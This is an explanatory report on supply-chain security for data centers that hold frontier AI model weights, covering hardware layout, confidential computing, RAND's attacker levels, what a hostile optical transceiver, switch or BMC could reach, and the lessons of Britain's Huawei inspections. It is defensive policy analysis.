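# Security risks of hosting frontier AI model weights alongside network and hardware components supplied by an adversary

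## What is inside an AI data center, and who supplies it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. It is mostly a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model does its work well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a paper on running a model without exposing it to the operator of the machines. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting AI data centers, points out that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

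Developers keep weights mainly in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Some researchers still had copies on their laptops in 2025, though Thiergart expected this practice to become less common. Data center equipment comes from many firms in several countries, some of which might want to steal a rival country's weights or sabotage its training runs. An adversary-supplied component is hardware, firmware or software from a firm that a hostile state could compel or infiltrate. A mixed-vendor data center uses such components alongside others from trusted suppliers. The harm an adversary-supplied component could do depends heavily on where it sits in the data center, so this section describes the layout first.

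### The machines

The most detailed public plans for AI data centers come from NVIDIA, the leading US maker of accelerators, which are the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA (2025) published a reference design for a cluster named DGX SuperPOD, which it describes as a twin of its own main research system. Real sites differ from this design, and some large operators use their own chips, but nearly all sites use the same kinds of parts.

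One rack in the design holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray contains four GPUs and two host processors, the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. It also has four network cards for traffic to other racks, two more for storage and management traffic, and flash drives. Nine more trays hold the switches that connect the rack's GPUs to one another. Eight power shelves supply the electricity. Liquid cools the GPUs and host processors, and air cools the rest. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies a newer rack that also has 72 GPUs but has 144 network cards for traffic to other racks, up from 72.

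A cluster of 9,216 GPUs, the largest NVIDIA lists, needs 1,040 switches just for the traffic between racks. An operator can buy this equipment from more than one company. For example, Cisco, the American network equipment maker, publishes a design that connects its own switches and optical parts to NVIDIA racks.

### The path of the weights

The weights start in storage, on machines that NVIDIA mostly leaves other companies to supply. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* names WEKA, VAST and DDN as possible suppliers, so a second company's equipment holds the complete file before any of it reaches an accelerator. Operators can encrypt the file in storage, which scrambles it so that only someone with the secret key can read it.

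When a job begins, the weights pass through a set of Ethernet switches to a network card in the compute tray. In NVIDIA's designs, this card is a small computer that runs networking, storage and security functions for the host. The weights then go from the card to the host processor or its memory, and from there to the accelerator.

Whether the host can read the weights on their way to the accelerator depends on how the operator sets up the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements for accelerators that support confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator and host software while the data is in use. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the host passes along weights it cannot read. In the second, the host decrypts the weights inside a protected area of its own processor, then encrypts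 them again for the accelerator. Only the second arrangement requires the model's owner to trust the host processor.

The weights must be decrypted, though, before the accelerators can compute with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were not yet usable at the scale and speed of large models. Accelerator memory is therefore the most sensitive point on the weights' route.

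A frontier model needs many accelerators working as one machine, joined by a high-speed network called the fabric. Inside a rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connections give each GPU 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Between racks, traffic runs over InfiniBand, a network technology built for supercomputers, or over Ethernet. Depending on how engineers have divided the model, the fabric can carry slices of the weights, intermediate results, or the corrections that training is about to apply to the weights. Because a switch in the fabric handles these fragments rather than a complete file, stealing weights there is harder than stealing them from storage, but still possible.

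Many of these links run over glass fiber, because copper cable cannot carry such fast signals far. A plug-in module called an optical transceiver sits at each end of the fiber and turns electrical signals into light and back. All traffic on the link passes through these modules.

During training, the cluster also sends weights back to storage. A training run lasts weeks or months and hardware fails, so the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart. NVIDIA notes that checkpoint files can reach terabytes and that training typically stops while the cluster writes them. Each checkpoint is another copy of the unfinished model that crosses the storage network and stays on the storage machines, so an operator who protects only the finished weights leaves most of the copies unprotected.

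Once training ends, the weights go to accelerators that serve users. A user's request enters through what NVIDIA calls the edge cluster, a group of machines that includes the firewalls. The accelerators compute an answer and send it back out, but the weights should stay in place. Serving users also involves more parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model's owner, the user whose data goes in, and the service provider that runs the hardware, often a cloud company. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company chooses the switches and transceivers, and the developer, which has the most to lose, may never see the parts list.

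### The management plane

Everything described so far belongs to the data path, which carries weights, training data and answers. The data center also has a management plane, the separate interfaces and networks that administrators use to configure, update, monitor and restart equipment.

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer on a server board that can control the server even when the main system is off. In the 2025 SuperPOD design, the BMCs connect to an out-of-band network, which is separate from the network that carries the work. The management ports of the switches, the storage machines, the power shelves and the power distribution units also connect to it. Model weights have no reason to be on this network, but someone who controls it can restart or reconfigure the machines that hold them. Flaws in BMCs have a long history and need a separate discussion.

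In some designs, the out-of-band management network is less separate than its name suggests. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for its DGX B300 systems puts user-facing services and out-of-band management on one physical Ethernet network and divides them virtually, with the switches labeling each kind of traffic and keeping the kinds apart. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for the newer Rubin NVL8 systems describes the management route as physically isolated, with its own outside links and spine switches (the upper layer that joins the other switches), but it also lists out-of-band traffic among the virtual networks that share the Ethernet fabric. An operator would have to check what the installers built. Where the division is only virtual, it depends on the shared switches to keep the traffic apart, and an operator cannot assume that a hostile switch will do so.

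Power and cooling systems also have controls. The racks run so hot that NVIDIA asks customers to connect the building management system, which oversees the site's physical plant, to the cluster's network. Chinese manufacturers are important suppliers of power and cooling equipment. The United States bought over 8,000 high-power transformers from China in 2025, up from under 1,500 three years earlier, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by Zhou in *The Standard*, a Hong Kong newspaper. A plain transformer has little or nothing to hack, but the USCC, a US congressional commission, regards Chinese energy components and systems more broadly as a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure (*Power Surge*, 2025).

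Nearly all of these devices, from the network card to the power shelf, depend on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts and runs its hardware. Firmware loads before the operating system and can persist after the system is reinstalled, so security software running on the operating system may not detect a change to the firmware. The usual defense is a root of trust, a protected part of a chip that checks the first piece of code, which then checks the next, and so on. The chip can then provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the device is and which software it runs. However, this proof is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. If a hostile party designed the root of trust or holds its secret key, a false attestation will look just like a true one.

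### What there is to protect

Security engineers sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts these as its three security objectives for frontier models. The draft describes how a site could reach Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND defined in 2024. Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

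Confidentiality means that nobody reads the weights without permission. It is the easiest of the three to lose permanently, because no one can recall a copy. An attacker can also steal weights without reading the file directly, by using side channels, which are information leaks through timing, traffic patterns, power use or emissions. Encryption alone does not prevent these leaks.

Integrity means that the weights, and the training run that produces them, are what the developer intended. An attacker who cannot steal a model might still make it worse. Thiergart argued that as a state's models catch up with a rival's, the state has less reason to steal the rival's models and more reason to delay their development. Thiergart also warned that a developer sabotaged just as AI begins to automate AI research might never catch up, and that even hidden sabotage that works slowly at first could waste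 enough resources to put the developer well behind.

Availability means that the cluster works when its owner needs it. An adversary may be able to disrupt it without an implant (hidden code or circuitry that gives an outsider access or control), by stopping shipments. The USCC cites China's restrictions on mineral exports as evidence that Beijing will use its hold on energy supply chains as leverage. Encryption cannot prevent a supplier from halting shipments or a switch from dropping traffic it cannot read. A measure that fully protected the weights from theft could therefore leave a training run as easy to interrupt as before.

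### Three meanings of "adversary-supplied"

The phrase covers situations that call for different remedies.

The most obvious case is a product from a high-risk vendor, a supplier that a government judges open to hostile state influence, whatever the quality of its products. Because the product carries the vendor's name, a government can put it on a list. The best-known list in the United States is the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes it as a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A high-risk vendor may not have to break in, since customers routinely give suppliers access for maintenance and install their updates.

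Equipment from a trusted brand can also contain parts made in the adversary's country. Checking only the label, or restricting only named companies, will miss these parts. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) traces the list's growth from particular suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made technology. *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) describes an emerging FCC framework that looks beyond brand and final assembly to chips, modules, firmware, the ownership of designs and the place of production. A part's origin does not determine what it can do, since a Chinese-made management chip runs code and a Chinese-made metal bracket does not, yet both count as foreign content.

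Someone can also tamper with a trusted product by altering it in transit or inserting hostile code into one of its updates. Checking the maker's nationality or banning certain firms would not catch such a product, because the maker is itself a victim. RAND's catalog of attacks on weights classes this tampering as a supply chain attack. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* summarizes that category as including the equipment an organization uses, compromised third-party code and vendors' access to critical systems. Defenders have to examine the product itself, so Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection, tamper detection and tests for counterfeits.

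Evidence about one of these situations is of little use in judging the others. A compromised update from an American software firm does not show that Chinese switches carry implants. Even if inspectors find nothing wrong with a Chinese switch, next year's update could be malicious.

### The case of optical transceivers

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025 and took about 60 percent of the revenue from transceivers for data communication. Zhongji Innolight, based in Shandong province, led with about 27 percent of revenue, and the American firm Coherent had about 17 percent.

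The share looks higher for the fastest modules, which AI clusters use. Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) gives Innolight over 40 percent of the market for 800-gigabit modules and an estimated 50 to 70 percent for 1.6-terabit modules. These figures deserve some caution because Xinhua is Chinese state media and was arguing that the world relies on China. Its overall total, over 60 percent for the seven Chinese firms in the top ten, comes from the research firm LightCounting and is consistent with Counterpoint's. Xinhua also reports that Innolight and its rival Eoptolink are in the supply chains of NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so a cluster of American-branded equipment may still contain Chinese modules.

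Replacing Chinese optical modules would take time. Suppliers shipped nearly 20 million modules in one quarter (Lightwave, *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market*). Counterpoint Research doubts that Western makers could replace the Chinese supply within 12 to 24 months, and warns that one missing batch can leave a billion dollars' worth of GPUs idle. US regulators drafted a ban on new models of Chinese modules in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*), but by mid-September the modules had avoided the curbs (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*).

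Chinese module makers also depend on foreign suppliers and customers. Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal-processing chips from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Overseas customers, mainly the large US cloud companies, provide more than 90 percent of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from the fastest modules. Final assembly and testing for American orders often take place in Thailand. A rule against Chinese modules would therefore miss the ones assembled there if it were based on the place of manufacture rather than the corporate parent.

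## What could an attacker gain from control of one component?

The risk from a Chinese-made optical module depends on what someone who controlled it could do. According to a Reuters report cited in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), the planned US ban reflects officials' fears that Chinese firms could steal data, install malware or interrupt service in American data centers. At an AI developer, an attacker might similarly aim to steal the weights, alter a model or its training run, or stop the cluster from working. Schuman describes the concern as valid but so far hypothetical. The risk also depends on who the attacker is, because an intelligence agency may find value in a part that is useless to a criminal gang.

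### RAND's scale of attackers

Most public work on this question starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on published records of attacks and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against targets other than AI models.

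The experts helped RAND score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds another 20, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. Three of the vectors are supply chain attacks:

| Attacker | Comparable effort | Through equipment and services the target uses | Through outside code in the target's software | Through vendors that hold the target's information |
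|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | 5 | 5 | 3 |
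| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The biggest jump in the estimated chance of success comes at OC3, the level of a criminal group with a million dollars and no government involvement. The experts thought such a group would probably succeed in attacking a company through its equipment or software.

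The 5 in the bottom row applies to an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remained. The equipment category covers everything an organization buys, so the score does not separate a switch from a laptop or a cloud service. The 5 is therefore not an 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model through a hostile switch. The experts also disagreed more about supply chain attacks than about ordinary hacking.

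Two other scores suggest that hardware is harder to exploit than the supply chain figures imply. Even OC5 scored only 2 for deliberate backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access, and it scored 3 for defeating the physical protections of hardware.

RAND also had reasons to think its scores might be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases will miss most of them. Estimates based on the full cost of an attack are also misleading, because a state that has already built a tool can reuse it cheaply.

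RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. A system at Security Level 3, for example, can likely stop OC3 attackers. The wording is weaker for Level 5, where RAND asks only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most OC5 operations. RAND normally introduces a defense at the lowest level where attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters. Attacks through equipment scored 2 for OC2, so a review of suppliers' security appears at Level 2, well below the levels meant for states.

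### What has built on it since

RAND's report covered only the theft of weights, not sabotage or interruption. Its lead author, Nevo, later wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposed a US government program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. According to Nevo, no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against top-priority state operations. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from manufacture to installation, including the shipping routes along which someone might tamper with it.

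Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) applied the same five classes of attacker to the techniques and know-how behind the models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found 44 attack vectors and defined five more security levels, which add to the protections for weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what to work on. A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

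The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) builds most directly on this earlier work and takes its adversary almost word for word from OC5. That adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion, state infrastructure, and access built up over decades. Besides weights, the draft covers AI research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models.

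The draft explains the billion-dollar cost of one operation by pointing to its main use case, a developer close to automating its own AI research. A model that can do such research could speed up work on every later model, so a rival state would have strong reasons to obtain it or to keep others from having it.

The definition's phrase about access built up over decades is the part most relevant to suppliers. A member of a team at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, wrote in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2020* (2020) that getting into a network is the hardest part of hacking, and that a vendor's maintenance access cuts the cost of that step to practically nothing. The writer was discussing telephone networks, where suppliers need constant access, and an AI data center can give its suppliers much less. But any access a hostile supplier does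 have saves the attacker money that can be spent on later steps.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most settings but are highly relevant when the opponent is OC5. Its example is a data center that rival governments would both have to trust. For China, an American accelerator would be an adversary-supplied component. Each government would need confidence that none of the companies behind the chips, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a weakness.

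### What each component can reach

Encryption between endpoints largely determines what a component can do with the data passing through it. With it, only the sending and receiving devices can read the data, and a built-in check detects any changes made on the way. If the endpoints are a storage server and an accelerator, no component between them can read the data.

The table describes what each component could reach if an adversary controlled it. The three middle columns assume unencrypted traffic.

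| Component | Stealing weights | Altering a model or run | Stopping service | With encryption between endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceiver | Carries all the data on one link, but has little means of sorting or sending it | Could report false diagnostics | Could cut its link | Carries only scrambled data; can still cut the link |
| Switch | Can read the pieces of a model that pass through it | Could change the data it forwards | Could drop traffic for many machines | Sees how much data moves, when and between which machines; can still drop it |
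| Network card | Can read weights as they enter or leave a server | Could change data on its way in or out | Could disconnect its server | Same limits as a switch, unless the card does the encrypting and is itself an endpoint |
| BMC | Is off the weights' normal path, but controls a server that holds them | Could change the server's settings or firmware | Could shut the server down | Little change, because its power over the server does not depend on reading traffic |
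| Host processor | Can read weights before they reach the accelerator | Could change weights or instructions | Could halt the server | Cannot read the weights if only the accelerator has the key; can if the host decrypts them |
| Accelerator | Holds weights in readable form while it computes | Could change the results | Could stop computing | Little change, because it must decrypt the data to use it |
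| Facility controls | Have no direct path to the weights | Have no direct path to the model | Could cut power or cooling | No change |

Encryption therefore helps most against hostile parts between the endpoints, including the transceivers and switches that have drawn so much political attention. It helps much less against a hostile accelerator and not at all against a hostile cooling system. It also has to work as designed, and the Australian writer in The Strategist remarks that spies fairly often find encryption that is badly set up. The same writer worried more about availability than secrecy.

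The transceiver row is the most disputed. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst whom Schuman interviewed, points out that modern modules often contain firmware, memory and a management interface, and may be able to influence how a data center monitors its traffic. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, calls the transceiver a "comparatively dumb device" and sees little near-term spying risk from the Chinese modules now on sale. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* notes that moving data out through a transceiver is not very easy. Two equipment vendors told the outlet that the government's real concern might be a supply chokepoint.

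These are opinions rather than test results. Mahapatra's argument is stronger on theft, because a module that can see a data stream still has to pick out the useful part and get it to someone. Most of Tsukerman's examples are other harms, such as false diagnostics, bad updates and delayed replacements, and Mahapatra's point does not rule those out.

Tsukerman would also worry about other equipment, including switches, programmable network cards, BMCs, storage controllers, power distribution units and cooling controllers. These all manage or control something, so a compromised one could affect a whole facility. Ranking the parts this way is reasonable, because a component that controls other machines deserves more scrutiny than one that only passes signals along.

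More research has been published on the host processor and accelerator. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, in which researchers showed that someone with physical access to a GPU could recover an entire neural network from unencrypted traffic between the GPU and its host. Encrypting that traffic is the direct defense. The survey also warns that hidden malicious circuits in an accelerator could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. Researchers have described these possibilities, but the survey does not present them as discoveries in commercial chips.

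The safer arrangement for the host, in which only the accelerator can unlock the weights, is not yet complete. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still rely on a protected area of the host processor to isolate their memory and check their code. They added that chipmakers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. An operator who puts trusted accelerators beside a suspect host processor therefore has a weaker guarantee than the table's last column might suggest.

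Facility controls, by contrast, are almost useless for theft but very useful for sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the security consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that the supply chain for American AI infrastructure is exposed to both espionage and denial operations. Gladstone, quoted in Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, calls Chinese-made parts in electrical substations possible back doors for sabotage, and says that such electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers. A 2021 assessment by the US National Intelligence Council, quoted in The Daily Beast, was more restrained. It judged that China's position as the leading supplier of advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks", without claiming that anyone had found an implant.

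### Why access is not yet theft

An attacker who controls a component that can read weights would still have to collect enough of the model to be useful, and a single switch may carry only fragments. The attacker would then have to get the data out of the building without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

The size of frontier model weights makes unauthorized copying easier to detect or prevent, according to RAND, which put them at terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. A site that serves users sends out mostly answers, which are tiny by comparison, so a copy of the weights should stand out. The SL5 draft would also physically limit how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights.

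An attacker's ability to get data out also depends on where the component sits. A transceiver deep inside the network fabric connects two machines in the same building and has no outside connection of its own. A switch at the edge of the site offers a better route, as does any device whose maker can log in from abroad to maintain it. The maintenance contract can therefore matter as much as the hardware. An operator who keeps the equipment but ends the supplier's remote access removes one of the main risks the supplier posed.

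Small secrets lack the protection that model weights get from their size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an algorithmic insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Cryptographic keys are also very small, and the SL5 draft treats their theft as seriously as the theft of weights. A component that could never send out a whole model might still send out secrets like these.

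Altering a model and stopping service are easier in one respect, because nothing has to leave the site. A defender who watches only outgoing traffic would therefore miss both. Operators notice at once when a cluster loses its cooling, but they might attribute a slightly worse training run to bad luck. An attacker who wants to keep a foothold would therefore wait to shut a site down until being discovered no longer matters, such as during a war. Companies have little commercial reason to prepare for this because, as Nevo observes, a backdoor planted for wartime use does not affect their profits in peacetime.

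### Would a supplier risk its reputation?

A common reply is that no successful company would sabotage its own customers. The leading Chinese makers of optical modules depend on overseas customers for their fastest products, and one proven implant could end that business. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) describes suppliers trying to calm investors after reports that the FCC might restrict new Chinese-made data center components. Proof of an implant would presumably cost suppliers much more than the mere possibility of a rule did.

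The sell-off was also much larger than the training costs a thief would avoid. RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The sell-off was almost a hundred times the larger figure. Newer models cost more to train, but stealing one would still be a very bad deal for a company that sells optical modules.

But the company may not be the one deciding. The Australian team asked what it could do if it had powers like those in China's 2017 intelligence law and could direct a supplier of 5G equipment. According to the essay in The Strategist, the team concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know", and that if someone did find out, it could plausibly deny everything. By then the customer would have spent billions and could not easily reverse course. Western makers could replace optical modules only slowly,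 so a customer who found an implant in one might also have to keep buying from the same country for a while.

A state would also care less about what a model cost to train than about the lead it gives a rival. If the model can automate AI research, that lead might matter more to the state than the optical industry's share price. If the state's own developers are close behind, delaying the rival becomes more attractive relative to stealing the model, as Thiergart argued.

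A supplier's good reputation doesn't protect its customers when the supplier is itself a victim. The Strategist's *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network* describes how Chinese hackers compromised the software update tool of ASUS, a Taiwanese hardware maker, and affected half a million customers to reach a few hundred target computers. It contrasts this with the American method of intercepting shipments on their way to a chosen target. Neither method requires the manufacturer's consent.

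The reputational argument therefore holds for most operations but is weak for the few that matter most. Access through a major supplier is valuable and easy to lose, so a government has good reason not to use it for routine spying. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and risking an entire export industry on one of them would be foolish. OC5 operations are rare by definition, and a frontier model close to automating AI research is the kind of target for which a government might accept the loss.

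Excluding a supplier could also weaken its restraint. The drafted US ban on new models would leave installed equipment in place, as Mahapatra pointed out to Schuman. A supplier that expects to lose the American market anyway has less to protect, while its older products keep running in American data centers. The installed equipment therefore needs separate attention, though this is not an argument against a ban.

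## What did the Huawei and ZTE disputes establish?

Telephone companies have dealt with installed equipment from distrusted suppliers for much longer than AI developers have. Huawei and ZTE are the two leading Chinese makers of telecom equipment, and the dispute over their place in Western networks is the largest public test of how to manage the use of a high-risk vendor's equipment. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Britain, which inspected Huawei's products for years and published the results. Britain had no such arrangement with any other high-risk vendor, so there is much less public evidence on ZTE.

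### How Britain inspected Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came to direct its work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three people who started work there in 2017 failed the clearance and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

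The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported each year on whether the arrangement was working. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Its members approved the reports unanimously, so Huawei's representative accepted the criticism in them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the center could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and had no major concerns.

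The inspectors had access to Huawei's source code and tested its equipment in replicas of the phone companies' networks. In 2018 a staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The NCSC wanted the center to check every relevant product at least once every two years.

When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei while British phone companies protected their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* records that they did this in 2019.

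### What the inspectors found

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software converts it into a binary, the form that a machine runs. Inspecting source code is useful only if the binary in the network was built from that code. The center therefore tried to build Huawei's products from source and compare the results with what Huawei shipped. The Board called a match "binary equivalence."

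The center could not get a match for most products. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code, and that its developers could not build the same product twice and get a consistent binary. Huawei sent all the code again, and the new packages were more complete. Engineers then got one of four pilot products to build reliably, but British phone companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. In 2019 the Board concluded that no one could be confident that the inspected code was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks."

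The inspectors traced the mismatches to a disorderly build process. For example, some of the virtual machines that Huawei used to build its software still contained remnants of earlier builds. This disorder explains the mismatches without any bad intent, but it would also have made a deliberate change harder to detect.

By the end of 2019 the center had matched eight product builds. Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases that it sold to British carriers from December 2020. A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, and the Board had already warned that it "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security."

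The code the inspectors read was often poor. In 2018 the center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies, including basic mistakes such as default passwords and weak cryptography. A newer version of Huawei's 4G base station software, which was supposed to include all its improvements, still had many major defects. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband, and phone companies had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action." Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major one in the process.

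Repairs could also take years. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system that its maker was about to stop supporting, and 18 months passed before work on the networks began. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards by the end of 2019. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, they updated or replaced another 35 percent in 2020, and another 23 percent reached the end of their supported life. The remaining quarter were still in use and needed work.

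Huawei announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. In 2019 the Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities." Two years later the Board credited Huawei with fixing most of the specific problems but saw no overall improvement in quality.

After giving fuller assurance in earlier years, the Board said in all three reports from 2018 to 2020 that it could provide "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei equipment. It added that even this was possible only because the center's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

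The NCSC did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference." In 2020 it added that, to the best of its knowledge, no one had exploited that set of vulnerabilities in Britain.

The Board's 2019 report did not conclude that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, although Huawei (2019) presented it as confirmation of this. The NCSC's view concerned the flaws that inspectors found, and no one could rule out a backdoor in software that they could not match to its source code. Still, cleared specialists examined Huawei's products for nearly a decade, and these reports do not describe any implants. That is evidence in Huawei's favor, although a well-made implant is hard to find.

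Whether a flaw was deliberate also matters less to a network's owner than the public argument suggested, because an attacker who knows about an accidental flaw can use it much like a planted one and deny responsibility more easily. The reports do not compare Huawei with its European rivals Ericsson and Nokia, so they cannot show how unusual its flaws were.

### Britain tries containment

In January 2020, while these problems were still unresolved, Britain decided to let Huawei stay in a limited role. NCSC (2020) advised phone companies to keep high-risk vendors out of the network core, which authenticates users, routes traffic and holds subscriber records. It also advised excluding them from management systems, security functions, network monitoring, internet gateways and the infrastructure for running network software on shared machines. The NCSC said the risk of using high-risk vendors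 for these functions "cannot be managed."

The NCSC set a 35 percent cap in most other parts of 5G and fiber networks. For 5G, the cap applied to both the share of traffic passing through a high-risk vendor's equipment and the share of base stations the vendor supplied. The NCSC chose the figure to balance the danger from such vendors against the danger of having too few suppliers.

Each network was also to use no more than one high-risk vendor, and sensitive networks, such as those that run government operations, were to use none. Phone companies could buy from a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed a plan for managing the risk, and it had done so only for Huawei.

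The NCSC assumed that some attacks on phone networks would succeed, so it wanted networks designed to keep intruders from reaching the most important functions. In *5G Cyber Security*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, called the decision practical and realistic from a purely technical perspective. Huawei was also content with the decision, which its vice-president, Victor Zhang, called "evidence-based" (Computer Weekly, *Huawei excluded from UK 5G core but retains place in radio network*).

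The policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to bar suppliers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. NCSC expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' chips or to develop new tools without American technology, which NCSC called a "truly Herculean task." The inspectors would then face unfamiliar products built in a hurry. The sanctions also covered the evaluation center, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and could stop new products from reaching it.

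On July 14, 2020, the UK government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC's published reasons were that Huawei's supply chain was about to change and that inspectors no longer expected to be able to vouch for its products. They did not include a newly discovered implant. A data center operator could face the same problem if it approves a switch after careful inspection and later receives the same model with a different chip inside.

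The NCSC also warned that replacing a large part of the national network quickly would be more dangerous than keeping the existing equipment, partly because phone companies would have almost no capacity left to defend against other attackers. It was willing to let phone companies keep buying fiber broadband equipment from Huawei for a short period, because Nokia was the only other established supplier.

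Removal became legally required in October 2022, with a deadline of the end of 2027 for 5G networks. The evaluation center moved to a separate company in November 2020 so that American sanctions would not stop its work.

### Australia rejects the line between core and edge

Australia had rejected containment well before Britain tried it. In August 2018, the Australian Government told phone companies that using vendors likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might leave a 5G network without adequate protection (Australian Government, 2018). It named no company, but Li and Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the rules shut out both Huawei and ZTE.

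The technical argument was about where a phone network carries out its sensitive functions. In older networks, these were in a well-protected core, separate from the edge, which consisted of the radios and other equipment that connect customers. In 5G, some of these functions move closer to the customer. The Australian government expected the distinction between core and edge to disappear over time, which would let an attacker use edge equipment to get around the core's protections. It said it had found "no combination of technical security controls" that reduced the risks enough.

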